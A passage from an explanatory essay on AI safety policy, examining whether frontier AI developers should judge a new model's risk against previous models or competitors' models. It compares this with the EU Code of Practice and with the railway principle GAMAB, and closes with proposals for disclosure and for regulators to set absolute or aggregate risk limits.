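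Risk could still creep upward if a company compared model B with model A, then model C with model B, and accepted a negligible increase each time. The Code limits this because the company must also find each model's risks acceptable in their own right. But the wording doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation because it was deemed "similarly safe" can serve as the next reference. If it can, the newest model could be several steps removed from the last one that outsiders tested.

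Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use the concept, because companies don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. METR (2025) included a section on the concept in a template that companies can adapt for their own frameworks, but that isn't evidence that companies use it.

The Code uses a looser comparison for security against theft. A model is exempt from the Code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The argument from marginal risk works best in cases like this, because the alternative is public and free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the EU's rules allow companies to rely on competitors' models when choosing safeguards against other risks.

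### The rail principle

European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the system's overall risk, so a new railway line could have slightly riskier platforms if its signalling reduced risk by at least as much.

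Suppose the existing system causes 10 deaths for a given amount of travel. No replacement may cause more than 10. If the first replacement causes only 8, it becomes part of the state of the art, and the next may cause no more than 8. If measurements are honest and accurate, the baseline can't get worse. In the example of five AI releases, the baseline got worse because developers allowed an increase in risk at every step.

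An existing railway has advantages as a baseline that a competitor's AI model lacks. Regulators have already accepted it, and it has a long accident record to compare with. A new signalling system also usually replaces the old one, whereas a new AI model is usually added to those already in use, so even a model that is only as dangerous as its competitor can increase the total risk. When a model can do something that no earlier one could, there may be no existing system to compare it with.

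Williams and colleagues point out that other industries seldom use a competitor's failures as a baseline. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had more fatal crashes. The nearest precedent they mention is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

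### How far does the case for marginal risk go?

Marginal risk is often much easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for calculating their probability. But researchers can often show that one model gives novices more help than another without knowing how many people will attempt an attack.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. There may be no known right answers for scoring either one, because outcomes take years to appear, are too costly to check or can't be known at all. An insurer could still compare how consistently its staff and an AI system treat identical claims. But the paper also observes that people often consider long-standing systems safe by convention. If an AI system improves on such a system, that doesn't show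 that either is safe enough.

Absolute risk is hard to estimate, which is a good reason to compare a model with the company's previous model or with the technology of 2023. It is a much weaker reason to compare the model with a competitor's model. To conclude that weaker safeguards would add little risk, a company has to estimate the competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and how many attackers would switch between the two models. These estimates may be no easier to make than an estimate of absolute risk.

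Marginal risk also measures the difference a decision makes. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes block legitimate users, such as biologists studying a disease. If every attacker already has an equally good alternative, a company's safeguards still have these drawbacks but prevent little harm. Part of Anthropic's argument is that a careful developer that withdraws from development altogether may also lose its chance to do safety research and influence regulation.

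A company that reasons this way usually treats its competitors' behaviour as given, but its own decision can change that behaviour. If relaxing its safeguards adds one unit of risk, and three competitors with similar clauses respond by adding one unit each, the marginal risk of its decision is four units. Careful companies also have more influence than the usual calculation suggests, because keeping strong safeguards denies competitors an excuse to weaken theirs.

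A comparison with competitors can help a company decide where its safeguards do the most good, but it can't show that the resulting risk is acceptable. Even a model that adds little risk adds to a total that may already be too high. Judging acceptability requires a limit on absolute risk or, where nobody can estimate that, a limit on the total increase since a fixed date.

No single company can enforce such a limit on the others, and a company that observes it alone may put itself at a disadvantage without keeping the total risk below it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A regulator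 with that power could set one limit for all developers and count each new model's risk against it.
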